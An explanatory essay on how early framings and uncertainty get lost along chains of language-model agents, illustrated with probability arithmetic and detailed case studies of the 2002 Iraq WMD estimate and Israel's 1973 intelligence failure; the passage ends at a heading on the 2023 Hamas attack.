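# Keeping an early framing from locking in across chains of language model agents

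## How a chain of agents can turn a guess into a certainty

A language model agent is a large language model that carries out a task, often with tools and documents, and passes on a result. Developers often connect agents in a chain, where each agent works on the output of the one before. A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes the next agent's input.

Agents in a chain divide work much as people in an office do, and they may share a weakness that has worried intelligence agencies for decades. Someone forms an initial idea of the problem, and the people who work on it later receive that idea along with the facts, build on it and leave out the "perhaps". By the time the report reaches its reader, nobody involved remembers that its central claim began as a guess.

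*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a common arrangement of four agents. A researcher gathers material from the sources, an analyst works out its implications, a writer turns the analysis into prose, and a reviewer checks the prose before it goes out. Each agent after the researcher receives only the text its predecessor wrote, without the source documents or any record of where a claim came from or how certain it was. The reviewer can therefore check the report for internal consistency but not against the evidence. In other systems, later agents can open the source documents or read everything written so far.

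Microsoft offers a short chain of this kind in Researcher, a research agent within its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. In a roadmap entry created in March, Microsoft (2026) describes a feature called Critique, in which GPT drafts a response and Claude, a model from a different company, reviews it for accuracy, completeness and citation integrity. The drafting model also does the planning and sourcing, according to TestingCatalog's *Microsoft 365 Copilot gets Critique and Council modes* (2026), so it has interpreted the question and selected the relevant material before the review begins. A second model may well improve the average report, but it might not catch a misconception of the problem by the first.

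### Wrong facts and wrong framings

A framing is a description of a problem that determines which explanations and evidence seem relevant. Suppose someone uses an employee's account to download a company's customer database at two in the morning. Two incident reports list the same time, account and files, but one opens with the words "insider threat" and the other with a statement that the cause is unknown.

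A researcher agent that starts from the first report has good reason to collect personnel records, door-badge logs and the employee's complaints about pay. The analyst agent then looks for a motive in them and may find one. If the researcher agent starts from the second report, it has equally good reason to look up the network address behind the login and search the employee's inbox for a phishing email. Either might show that an outsider had stolen the password.

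A plain factual error is easier to catch than a framing like "insider threat". If the report puts the download at 40 gigabytes and the server log records 4, anyone with the log can see the mistake. But every sentence that the chain builds on "insider threat" may be true. The employee did complain about pay, and the account did download the files. The harm comes from what nobody collected, and someone checking the finished report line by line will find no line about the missing network address. The two kinds of error overlap somewhat, since "insider threat" is also a claim that an investigation could refute. But the framing affects whether agents look for the evidence that would refute it, which a wrong download size seldom does.

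Language models respond to framing in single questions. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) defines the framing effect as a change in a model's answers caused by how a question is framed, while the evidence and the fact that evidence establishes stay the same. In one example, a person wants to sue a national chain over a branch that has since closed and needs to know which office to name in the claim. The model correctly answered yes when asked whether this was a "courts" question, but it also answered yes when asked whether it was a "consumer" question, which was wrong. Across nine open models, none near the current frontier, good accuracy on individual wordings did not guarantee that a model would get every wording of the same case right. Kim and colleagues distinguish this from flattery of the user because, in their account, the model reasons from a false assumption in the question.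 An agent in a chain can meet such assumptions in the previous agent's output, even when no user is present.

Anchoring occurs when an early value or judgment influences later judgments more than it deserves to as evidence. The standard account for intelligence work is Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of his articles for CIA analysts. In the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, he describes an experiment in which people estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are in Africa by adjusting an arbitrary starting figure. Those who started from 10% gave an average estimate of 25%, while those who started from 65% gave an average of 45%. Heuer adds that an analyst who takes over a subject may be anchored by a predecessor's estimates in the same way, and that warning people about anchoring does not eliminate it.

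An agent that receives a verdict at a handoff is in much the same position as that new analyst. The verdict may deserve some weight, since the earlier agent may have seen documents that the later one has not. Anchoring begins when the later agent gives the verdict more weight than the evidence behind it supports.

Lock-in occurs when later evidence no longer changes an early framing. This can happen because nobody looks for contrary evidence, as with the phishing email, or because somebody fits the evidence to the existing story when it arrives. For example, if the network address does turn up and belongs to another country, an agent given the framing "cause unknown" would take it as pointing to an outsider, while an agent given "insider threat" can take it as a sign that the employee was covering her tracks.

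The remaining term, compounding certainty, means that confidence rises along a chain without new evidence to justify it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a closely related effect, in which a fragile decision reaches the next agent in such a clean form that the agent trusts it too much. Simple arithmetic shows two ways confidence can grow without new evidence.

### Three judgments at 80%

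Return to the incident, and let the researcher agent judge it 80% likely that the employee herself logged in, rather than a thief with her password. If she did, the analyst agent judges it 80% likely that she copied the files on purpose and not through some badly configured backup. If both of those hold, the writer agent judges it 80% likely that she meant the files for a competitor. The probability that all three hold is

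0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51%. The accusation that the employee stole the data for a competitor is barely better than a coin toss.

The text that agents pass to each other can give a very different impression. The researcher writes that "the employee probably logged in". The analyst takes the login as fact and adds that she probably copied the files on purpose. The writer takes the deliberate theft as fact and adds a "probably" about the competitor. A reader of the final report sees one "probably" where there should be three, and takes the accusation to be 80% likely. If the writer also cuts the last "probably" to shorten the summary, the reader takes the accusation as settled. This can happen even if each agent's own judgment was reasonable.

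Heuer does a similar calculation for human analysts. If a scenario depends on three events that are each 70% likely, its probability is about 34%, and a fourth such event lowers it to 24%. He writes that people avoid the multiplication by thinking as though the probable events had already happened, or by roughly averaging the probabilities, which leaves the scenario at 70% however many events it includes. Plausible details can then make a scenario seem more likely, although each added event makes it less likely. Building a judgment on earlier judgments without carrying their uncertainty forward is known as layering, and it played a part in the 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons.

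Multiplying is valid here only because each 80% is a probability given that the earlier judgments are true. Confidence scores that agents report separately can't simply be multiplied. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a coin. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time, and an agent reports 50% for each, which is perfectly calibrated. If both steps succeed whenever the same coin lands heads, the whole task succeeds half the time, but if one step needs heads and the other needs tails, it never succeeds. Multiplying the two scores gives 25%, which is wrong in both cases. Even if agents passed a confidence score at every handoff, calculating the chance that the whole chain is right would still require knowing how their errors were linked.

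### One piece of evidence, counted three times

Confidence can also climb when every agent states its confidence openly. Suppose an insider and an outsider are at first equally likely culprits, and what the server log shows is three times as likely if an insider was responsible as if an outsider was. The odds are then 3 to 1 for an insider, or a 75% probability.

Under Bayes's rule, you can multiply the odds from two pieces of evidence if they are independent. The second agent receives the first agent's verdict and the same log. It treats the verdict as independent evidence worth 3 to 1, treats the log as another 3 to 1, and multiplies them. The third agent does the same with the second agent's verdict.

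| Agent | What the agent combines | Odds for an insider | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The log | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Second | The first agent's verdict and the log | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Third | The second agent's verdict and the log | 27 to 1 | 96% |

All three agents have read the same log, so the probability of an insider should stay at 75%. The inflated figure also makes lock-in more likely. Suppose a new finding is nine times as likely if an outsider was responsible. An agent that had stayed at 3 to 1 for an insider would now favour an outsider by 3 to 1, but one that had reached 27 to 1 would still favour an insider by 3 to 1. Its reasoning would still appear to take the finding fully into account.

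Economists have studied the same mistake in people. Eyster and Rabin (2010) model a line of people who each receive some private information, see what everyone before them chose, and then choose for themselves. Each person naively assumes that everyone before them acted on private information alone. The third person therefore counts the first person's information twice, the fourth counts it four times, and so on. Fully rational people in this setting would eventually learn the truth. In simulations of the main example, the naive people became fully confident of something false 11% of the time, even though new information arrived at every step. Eyster and Rabin acknowledge that total naivety is an unrealistic simplification.

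Their model also casts some doubt on the obvious fix of letting every agent see everything written before it. If the third agent in the table saw both earlier verdicts and treated each as separate evidence, it would in effect count the log four times and reach odds of 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. A full transcript helps only if the agent notices from it that both verdicts rest on the same log.

All of this arithmetic assumes the mistake, so it shows only what can happen. Whether real chains make the mistake is an empirical question, and a test of current models suggests that the answer depends heavily on the model. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports on a yes-or-no matter, three from each of two sources, and stated in numbers how far reports from one source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001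 of the exact probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did much worse. When three reports from one source were certain to agree, they should have counted as one report, but it counted them as about 2.9. GPT-6 Luna erred in the other direction and stayed too close to the starting probability.

Telling a model to count each source only once isn't a safe remedy either. Shao and colleagues found that this instruction helped Haiku when the reports were effectively copies, but made Opus and Sol less accurate whenever the reports carried some separate information.

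The two strong models were told explicitly about the dependence, but an ordinary handoff may not mention it, so an agent that could correctly account for it may never learn that it needs to. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) warns that as agents summarise and recirculate reports, the common source gets harder to recognise, until a connection that some agent only inferred is treated as a verified conclusion.

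### Two families of remedy

Some remedies require an analyst or an agent to write down rival hypotheses. The National Academies trace these structured analytic techniques, which are fixed written procedures for limiting bias, to Heuer's work, and note that former intelligence officers devised most of them. One is Heuer's own Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which scores each piece of evidence against several explanations. In the incident, an agent would list an insider, an outsider with a stolen password, and a faulty backup as possible causes, then ask which pieces of evidence distinguish them. This challenges the framing directly, but it may come too late. If the researcher has gathered only personnel records before an analyst agent draws up the list, the analyst has little evidence for judging the outsider hypothesis. An agent may also list three explanations and then argue for the one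 it inherited.

The other family has someone work the problem again from the original evidence, without seeing the earlier answer. Heuer suggested rethinking a problem from scratch to escape an anchor, but admitted that no experiment had shown that people could do it. Starting from scratch is easier for language models, because a developer can open a new session that contains the documents but not the earlier answer. The original question must also be neutral, because a second agent that receives the report headed "insider threat" begins with the same framing as the first, even in a new session.

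Microsoft's Critique doesn't fully do this, because Claude reads GPT's draft. A companion feature, Model Council, comes closer. It shows responses from different models side by side, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program*.

Agreement between agents that work separately is easy to overrate. If three agents each study the log and arrive at 75%, the probability of an insider is still 75%, because they all used the same log. Their agreement is evidence that none of them misread it, but that evidence is weaker if they tend to misread logs in the same way. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that three agents from one model family, or with one set of retrieved documents, may supply much less independent information than you would expect from three separate messages.

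## The 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative joint judgment they produce. In it, they reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched for the weapons, found no biological stockpile, no substantial chemical one, and no evidence that Iraq had tried to resume nuclear work after 1991.

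Two official inquiries traced how the analysts had become so sure. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff reviewed more than 20,000 pages of assessments and source reports for its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). A presidential commission, usually called the WMD (weapons of mass destruction) Commission, published *Case Study* (2005) as the Iraq chapter of its report. Both inquiries describe a chain of people in which collectors passed reports to analysts, analysts passed judgments to other analysts, and drafters passed a summary to officials who had to decide whether to go to war.

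### Nineteen days

Senators asked for the estimate in September 2002 so that Congress could use it while debating whether to authorise force. The officers who manage such estimates told Senate Intelligence Committee staff that they would ideally have about three months to write one. This time they had their instructions by 12 September, and the estimate was printed on 1 October. To save time, they began with language from papers the agencies had already written, and the finished estimate built on twelve earlier intelligence products. Analysts from the agencies had one all-day meeting to go through the draft.

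A panel of outside experts would normally also have read the estimate, but the managers skipped that step. The vice chairman of the council responsible for the estimate later said outsiders would only have formed an "amen chorus", because "there was nobody out there with different views". Inside the government, however, agencies had been arguing about the main evidence for a nuclear programme since spring 2001.

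The WMD Commission concluded that the short deadline did not substantially affect the judgments. If that's right, much of the problem was what the drafters had inherited. In February 2004 the CIA's deputy director for intelligence spoke to her analysts about "the danger of inherited assumptions". She thought this might be the most important part of their craft to examine, and asked how the agency could avoid "passing along assumptions that haven't been sufficiently questioned or examined".

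The intelligence agencies' ordinary review process was not well suited to catching errors. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the manager who approves an intelligence paper often hasn't read the raw reports behind it, and colleagues often edit a senior analyst's paper without reviewing its substance. A manager who hasn't read the raw reports can check little more than a reviewer agent that receives a finished text without its sources.

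### What the Senate committee concluded

The committee's Conclusion 1 is that most of the estimate's major judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. The drafters overstated the intelligence on chemical and biological weapons by writing that Baghdad "has" them. Analysts had evidence that Iraq could make such weapons, was trying to buy materials with both military and civilian uses, and had never fully accounted for its old stocks. From this they could reasonably have concluded that Iraq might still have some.

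Conclusion 2 concerns what the agencies told their readers about uncertainty. Most of what analysts knew about the weapons programmes dated from before the 1991 Gulf War, but the drafters presented their beliefs as knowledge. Some of the doubts they did express made the threat look larger. For instance, they wrote that they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's weapons efforts because Iraq was hiding the rest, but did not explain that the programmes might instead be dormant.

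In Conclusion 3, the committee blames a collective presumption that Iraq had active and growing programmes. It calls this "group think", the psychologist Irving Janis's term for members of a group bending their opinions towards what they take to be the consensus. The presumption shaped the evidence as well as its interpretation. The collectors who gathered reports from human sources had instructions to find out the extent of production and the location of hidden stocks, but not whether Iraq had banned weapons at all. Analysts and collectors treated sources who reported weapons as valuable and assumed that those who denied the weapons existed were lying or ill-informed.

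The 2002 estimate had the same problem as an incident report headed "insider threat", but its framing also determined which witnesses seemed believable.

In Conclusion 5, the committee also faults managers at every level for failing to encourage analysts to challenge their assumptions or consider other explanations. It thinks this was likely in part because the managers shared the presumption.

### Layering

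The Senate Intelligence Committee's Conclusion 4, on layering, is the most relevant to chains of agents. Layering means building an assessment mainly on earlier judgments, with little new reporting. The committee calls this a legitimate and often useful way to connect reports and understand complex problems, but it criticizes analysts who neither factor the accumulated uncertainty into the new assessment nor tell the reader about it.

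The committee's example begins with a truck:

1. Analysts judged that the presence of a particular type of tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
2. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons between sites in the spring of 2002.
3. Largely on that basis, the estimate's drafters wrote that Iraq had resumed production of chemical agents and had stockpiled as much as 500 tonnes, much of it in the past year.

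The first two steps are hedged with "possible" and "might", but readers of the estimate saw only the third and could not have known that so much of it depended on the trucks.

The WMD Commission gives a slightly different account of the 500 tonnes, tracing the figure mainly to gaps in Iraq's declarations, its production capacity and the size of its stockpile before 1991. The trucks supported the two claims that made the threat look urgent: that production had resumed and that much of the stock was new. These claims were a change from earlier assessments, in which analysts had found no evidence of large-scale production.

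The truck evidence had a further weakness that the chemical weapons analysts didn't know about. In March 2002 the United States began photographing suspect sites and ammunition depots much more often. Analysts then saw more of the suspicious trucks and inferred that Iraq was moving more weapons. Satellites had rarely photographed some depots before, so analysts had no earlier level of activity there to compare with. The Commission thinks the apparent increase may have come at least partly from the extra photographs. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites and attributed the activity to ordinary maintenance and supply.

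A system of agents could easily repeat this mistake. If a researcher agent runs twice as many searches on one suspect as on the others and passes on only the hits, the agent that receives them may see a growing pattern of suspicious conduct. It would need to know how many searches the first agent ran on each suspect to tell whether the extra hits came from more suspicious conduct or just more searching.

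Analysts also layered judgments across subjects. One senior analyst told the Commission that he and other chemical weapons analysts had been drifting towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Then reports of a secret biological programme arrived, and they reasoned that if Iraq was making and hiding biological weapons, it was probably doing the same with chemical ones. Some of the confidence in the chemical finding therefore came from the biological one, but the estimate covered them in separate sections, which could make them look like two findings that supported each other.

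### From hypothesis to presumption

The WMD Commission considered it reasonable for analysts to hypothesize that Iraq still had weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. After the Gulf War, the agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought, and in 1998 it ended cooperation with the United Nations inspectors. The problem with the hypothesis, in the Commission's view, was that "over time, it hardened into a presumption".

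It describes two effects of this hardening. First, analysts reversed the burden of proof. CIA nuclear analysts said they could have concluded that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme only if a very well-placed and reliable human source had given them specific information that it wasn't. Second, they began to treat contrary evidence as a sign of Iraqi deception. Once an analyst reads both the presence and the absence of evidence as support for a framing, more evidence of the same kind can't dislodge it.

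Repetition reinforced the presumption. The President and a few senior officials received short intelligence articles every morning, and the Commission warns that "a daily drumbeat of reports on the same topic" looks like confirmation even when every report comes from one source. When an official asked a follow-up question, the answer often went out as another article, which could make the subject look more important to the other readers.

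Analysts had a similar problem, because they usually couldn't tell from CIA reports whether a series came from one source or several. Foreign intelligence services also shared reports without identifying the sources, which the Commission gives as one reason why Western services seemed to agree about Iraq. This made it easy to double count evidence, as with the three agents who read one server log, but here the analysts often couldn't have discovered the common source even if they had looked for it.

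### Curveball

The claim that Iraq had biological weapons depended mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile facilities. That service refused to let American officers question him but passed its notes to the Defense Department's human intelligence service, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

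Each group in this chain relied on another to check the source. According to the WMD Commission, the Defense Department's officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and believed that analysts were responsible for deciding whether he was credible. The analysts found his account technically plausible and consistent with other information, but they had no way to check whether he had been where he said.

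Meanwhile, the agencies' wording became more certain. In December 2000, analysts wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001, the CIA judged in a paper based on his reports that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In September 2002, the director of the CIA told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production units. In the estimate, the agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons and attributed the claim about mobile facilities to multiple sources.

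The other sources added very little. Three people had supplied one report each, and one of them later withdrew his story. Another was already known to be a fabricator, and the Defense Department had issued a notice saying so in May 2002. But it had not recalled his original report or attached the notice to it, and analysts began using the report again two months later, which shows that a correction is of little use if people can still find the original without it.

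The drafters also described Curveball as "credible". The Commission believes they meant only that what he described was technically possible, but an ordinary reader would take the word to mean that he was reliable. This differs from dropping a "perhaps", because the word was passed on but its meaning changed.

Warnings about Curveball reached the CIA over several years. In 2001, two foreign services noted that satellite images showed a wall across the path that his mobile trailers supposedly used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites. In April 2002, another foreign service described some of his behaviour as "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators", though it was still inclined to believe much of what he reported. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling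 Curveball called him "crazy" and worried that he was making things up.

The dispute was sharpest at a CIA meeting on 19 December 2002. An operations officer argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball, and that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to a certain place. A biological weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting thought the analyst knew the case best, and he played down the doubts in the summary he wrote.

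The participants remember differently how far up the doubts were passed. The Commission is confident that they reached the CIA's deputy director in some form, though he did not remember anyone telling him that Curveball might be a fabricator. It observes that the criticism "grew less pointed when expressed in writing and as the issue rose". Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations in February 2003, and the Commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had warned him of the doubts.

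After the war, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the mobile programme had begun at his office. Travel records showed that he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at a fatal accident during production. American officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and the CIA soon withdrew his reports.

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgment also rested on weak evidence, but in this case some analysts got the answer right in time. In March 2001, the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for use in a bomb. Analysts at the Department of Energy, the government's main experts on nuclear technology, agreed that this was possible but thought it much more likely that the tubes were for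 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Energy analysts.

The Department of Energy had good technical reasons to doubt that the tubes were meant for centrifuges, as the WMD Commission recounts. The tubes would have made such inefficient centrifuges that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to produce material for one bomb a year. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, and Energy pointed out that no country with a secret weapons programme had ever run that many. Iraq had also told inspectors in 1996 that it used tubes of the same alloy in its rockets. The dimensions were identical too, including wall thickness. Energy published detailed assessments of the rocket tubes in August 2001.

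The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official authority on conventional weapons, nevertheless judged it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. This made the CIA more confident in its own view. But the centre's two main rocket analysts later said that they had not known the dimensions of Iraq's rockets, the most relevant fact, when they made the judgment.

In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency declined because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

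When the agencies met to agree on the estimate, two more supported the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the drafters recorded the views of Energy and State as dissents. One senior official later complained that the process gave the FBI "the same vote" as the Department of Energy, whatever the subject. The agencies took even stranger positions on the wider question of whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

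| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough without them? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy | No | Yes | Yes |
| State | No | No | At most to a limited extent |

The other evidence included attempts to buy magnets and machine tools, the regrouping of nuclear scientists, and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger, which turned out to rest on forged documents. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding without the tubes. Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but found the rest sufficient. Anyone who agreed with Energy about the tubes and with the CIA that the other evidence was insufficient would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding. The drafters described the majority position as the view of "most agencies",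 which concealed this disagreement. A developer who polls several agents on a conclusion without comparing their reasons could get the same kind of agreement.

### A dissent that nobody had to answer

The Energy Department's work on the tubes is the closest thing in this history to independent re-derivation. Although its analysts knew the CIA's answer and shared the general belief that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, they went back to the physical evidence and used their own expertise. The CIA also sought an outside opinion. It hired contractors to analyse the tubes, gave them only its own information, and had their answer in a day. The Senate Intelligence Committee saw no real challenge to the CIA's view in this and called it an example of "collective rationalization".

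When the CIA had the tubes tested, it didn't invite the Department of Energy's experts. One CIA analyst explained to committee staff that "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

So the independent answer was better but had little effect, because the procedure required the majority only to record a dissent. Nobody had to resolve the disagreement before publishing, even though obtaining the Italian specifications might have largely resolved it. The director of the CIA told the committee that he hadn't known of the dispute until the estimate was being drafted in September 2002, about eighteen months after the dispute began. He added that he didn't expect to hear of such disagreements before the agencies met to write an estimate.

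Printed dissents could still be left out of later papers. Kerr (2004) recounts in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the State Department's analysts had called the reports about African uranium "highly dubious" in the estimate, but some later papers omitted this, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration. John McLaughlin, then acting head of the CIA, admitted that the estimate's opening summary lacked adequate qualifications, but argued that anyone who read the whole document would find "ample material for serious debate". This is a fair point about the document but a weaker defence of the process, since busy readers rely on summaries and the estimate ran to 90 pages.

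Judging by the tubes case, a chain of agents needs more than a second agent that works out the answer separately. It also needs a rule for what happens when the answers differ. The rule might require the system to identify the fact on which the two agents disagree and look it up before anything moves to the next stage. If the system only adds "one agent disagreed" to the file, a later summary can leave that line out.

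### Challenges that nobody ordered

The agencies already had ways to test a consensus. A "red team" builds the case for a rival view or plays the adversary, and a devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that nobody used either method on the question of whether Iraq had active programmes, and took this as a sign of how strongly the agencies presumed that it did. New CIA analysts were taught about assumptions and biases, but the committee remarked that this seemed to be the first lesson they neglected.

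An optional check is weak here because people ask for a challenge when they have doubts, and the analysts had none. According to the WMD Commission, the agencies did not produce a single paper in twelve years on the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons. The senior officer for the region said the idea was so far from analysts' understanding of Iraq that it would have been very hard to publish even as a red-team exercise. A compulsory challenge, like the one Israel introduced when it set up a permanent office of devil's advocates, would at least not depend on someone having doubts first.

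The Commission wanted formal groups of this kind, "licensed to be troublesome", but considered them insufficient because they test a judgment others have already formed. It also wanted analysts to weigh each piece of evidence against alternative hypotheses from the start.

### Politics, and whether better method would have helped

The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Patterns* (2004) argues that assessments before 2002 were generally accurate and cautious, and that such a sudden change suggests causes beyond faulty analysis. Neither official inquiry found evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that the Senate committee's members disagreed sharply on the question. Kerr notes that three Democratic senators argued that officials had applied pressure through their public statements and by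 repeatedly asking analysts to revise their judgments.

The WMD Commission's chronology partly answers this objection. The biological assessments began to shift in 2000 and the nuclear ones in 2001, before the debate over war in autumn 2002, but the chemical assessment changed in 2002. Analysts also told the Commission that the approaching war had led them to assume the worst, and they did not explain this in the estimate. A Department of Energy analyst denied that there had been political pressure but admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. The political climate and the inherited assumptions probably reinforced each other, but a single case can't show how much each contributed.

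The political scientist Robert Jervis and others argue that better methods would have lowered the agencies' confidence more than they would have changed their conclusion. The Commission accepts much of this. It thinks that even a serious study of Saddam Hussein's political situation would probably have led analysts to conclude that he still had weapons. He had destroyed his stocks in 1991 but let others believe that he might still have them, partly to deter Iran. Probably only six or seven senior officials knew that he had none, and his own generals were surprised when he told them so in late 2002. The Commission mainly faults the agencies for not being more candid about what they didn't know.

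The reply is convincing for the general belief that Iraq had kept something, but less so for the specific claims that made the estimate alarming. The Commission holds that an even-handed look at the tubes should have indicated that they were for rockets, and without the tubes the CIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Better methods could well have changed that conclusion.

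Lower confidence would also have mattered because new evidence was about to arrive. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. They found no sign of biological weapons work at an institute the estimate had named as a suspected production site, and the nuclear inspectors found everything they saw consistent with Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets. Analysts who had written in October that Iraq "may have" weapons would have had good reason to reconsider. Instead, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, analysts attributed the first finding to the inspectors' inexperience, and the CIA responded to the second by suggesting that Iraq was fooling the nuclear inspectors.

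## Israel's warning failures of 1973 and 2023

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on 6 October 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israel's military intelligence directorate, which produces the national intelligence estimate, then set up a permanent department to argue against the directorate's conclusions. Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza, took Israel by surprise again on 7 October 2023.

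The American failure can't show whether a compulsory challenge would have helped, because nobody ordered a red team to question whether Iraq had weapons. Israel did require such a challenge in 2023. According to press reports, the head of the department responsible for it first warned in writing sixteen days before the attack.

### The Conception

In November 1973 the Israeli cabinet set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice of the Supreme Court. In its interim report, the Agranat Commission (1974) blamed the surprise first on the analysts' "obdurate adherence" to a theory known as the Conception, which had two premises:

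1. Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, especially at the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force.
2. Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

Under the premises, the risk of war on both fronts depended on whether Egypt had the aircraft. As long as it didn't, an analyst could discount Egyptian preparations because Egypt wasn't ready, and Syrian preparations because Syria wouldn't fight alone.

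In the days before the war, the directorate's research department received many warnings. Analysts interpreted the Syrian build-up as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those Egypt had held before. An exercise was a reasonable first guess, since troops preparing for one look much like troops preparing for an attack. But the forces along both fronts were larger than ever before, which should have counted against that guess.

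Prime Minister Golda Meir held a consultation on 3 October 1973. *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* (1974), the commission's report as printed in the *Journal of Palestine Studies*, records that the head of research, Brigadier-General Aryeh Shalev, called a joint war unlikely because he saw no change in how the enemy assessed the balance of forces in Sinai. Nobody present disagreed. Meir put the situation on the borders on the agenda for the cabinet meeting of 7 October, but the war began on 6 October.

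On 5 October the analysts' confidence began to falter, but they still gave war a "low probability". At about 4:30 the next morning the director of military intelligence, Major-General Eli Zeira, finally warned that war would begin at 18:00 that day, but it began at about 14:00.

The commission also criticised Zeira for promising army commanders that he would always give them enough notice of an all-out war to call up the reserves in an orderly way. They relied on this promise so completely that they had no detailed plan for using regular troops alone to hold off a surprise attack by both enemies. This was layering again, because the promise could be no more reliable than the estimates behind it. Zeira also held back from extra measures that might have brought in important information.

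Zeira had been in his post for only a year, and the commission noted that he had inherited his directorate's established patterns of thought. Shalev testified that he had been willing to re-examine the Conception from time to time, but the commission found from his department's papers that his evaluations always stayed within it.

Some officers did disagree. Drawing on the commission's declassified records, Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that one intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) quotes the historian Uri Bar-Joseph as saying that many people in military intelligence warned of the danger and that Zeira ignored them.

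### A department to argue the other side

The Agranat Commission concluded that one organisation's monopoly on evaluating intelligence played a major part in the failure. It recommended that the prime minister appoint an intelligence adviser to offer an independent view. Yosef Kuperwasser, who ran the military intelligence directorate's research division until 2006, explains in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that several attempts to create the post failed because the intelligence agencies opposed it and prime ministers didn't want a go-between. Other changes lasted longer. The army's regional commands began to produce competing analyses, and the Mossad (the foreign intelligence service), the Shin Bet (the domestic security service) and the foreign ministry formed their own analysis departments.

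Military intelligence also created its review department, better known as the devil's advocate unit or Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, traces the unit to the commission's recommendations. American intelligence agencies tried a devil's advocacy programme after the same war, as Marchio (2023) describes in *Analytical Tradecraft*.

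Kuperwasser says that the Israeli department regularly wrote papers disputing the analysis divisions' assessments, and that it wrote about sudden changes for the worse even when the defence establishment thought them unlikely. Its memos went straight to the director of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers, so a manager who disliked a memo could not block it. Kuperwasser describes the department's officers as experienced and creative, and says that analysts thought highly of them and that their conclusions received "strong consideration". He had been in charge of the analysts whose work the department criticised, so he knew it well but also had some interest in presenting the arrangement favourably.

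Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo disagreeing with his or her own department, and senior officers were not supposed to hold it against the author. Analysts rarely wrote these memos. Kuperwasser suggests that the official assessment may already have included their views. They may also have thought that a memo was not worth the trouble.

One of the department's best-known dissents came during the 2006 war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs, a university blog, the devil's advocate argued from intelligence reports that Hezbollah had Iranian anti-ship missiles. Naval intelligence denied it, the crew of an Israeli warship off Lebanon had not switched on its anti-missile system, and a missile killed four people aboard. The department was right, but the people who needed the warning did not act on it, although the blog cites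 the case as an example of the devil's advocate making an impact.

### The belief that Israel had deterred Hamas

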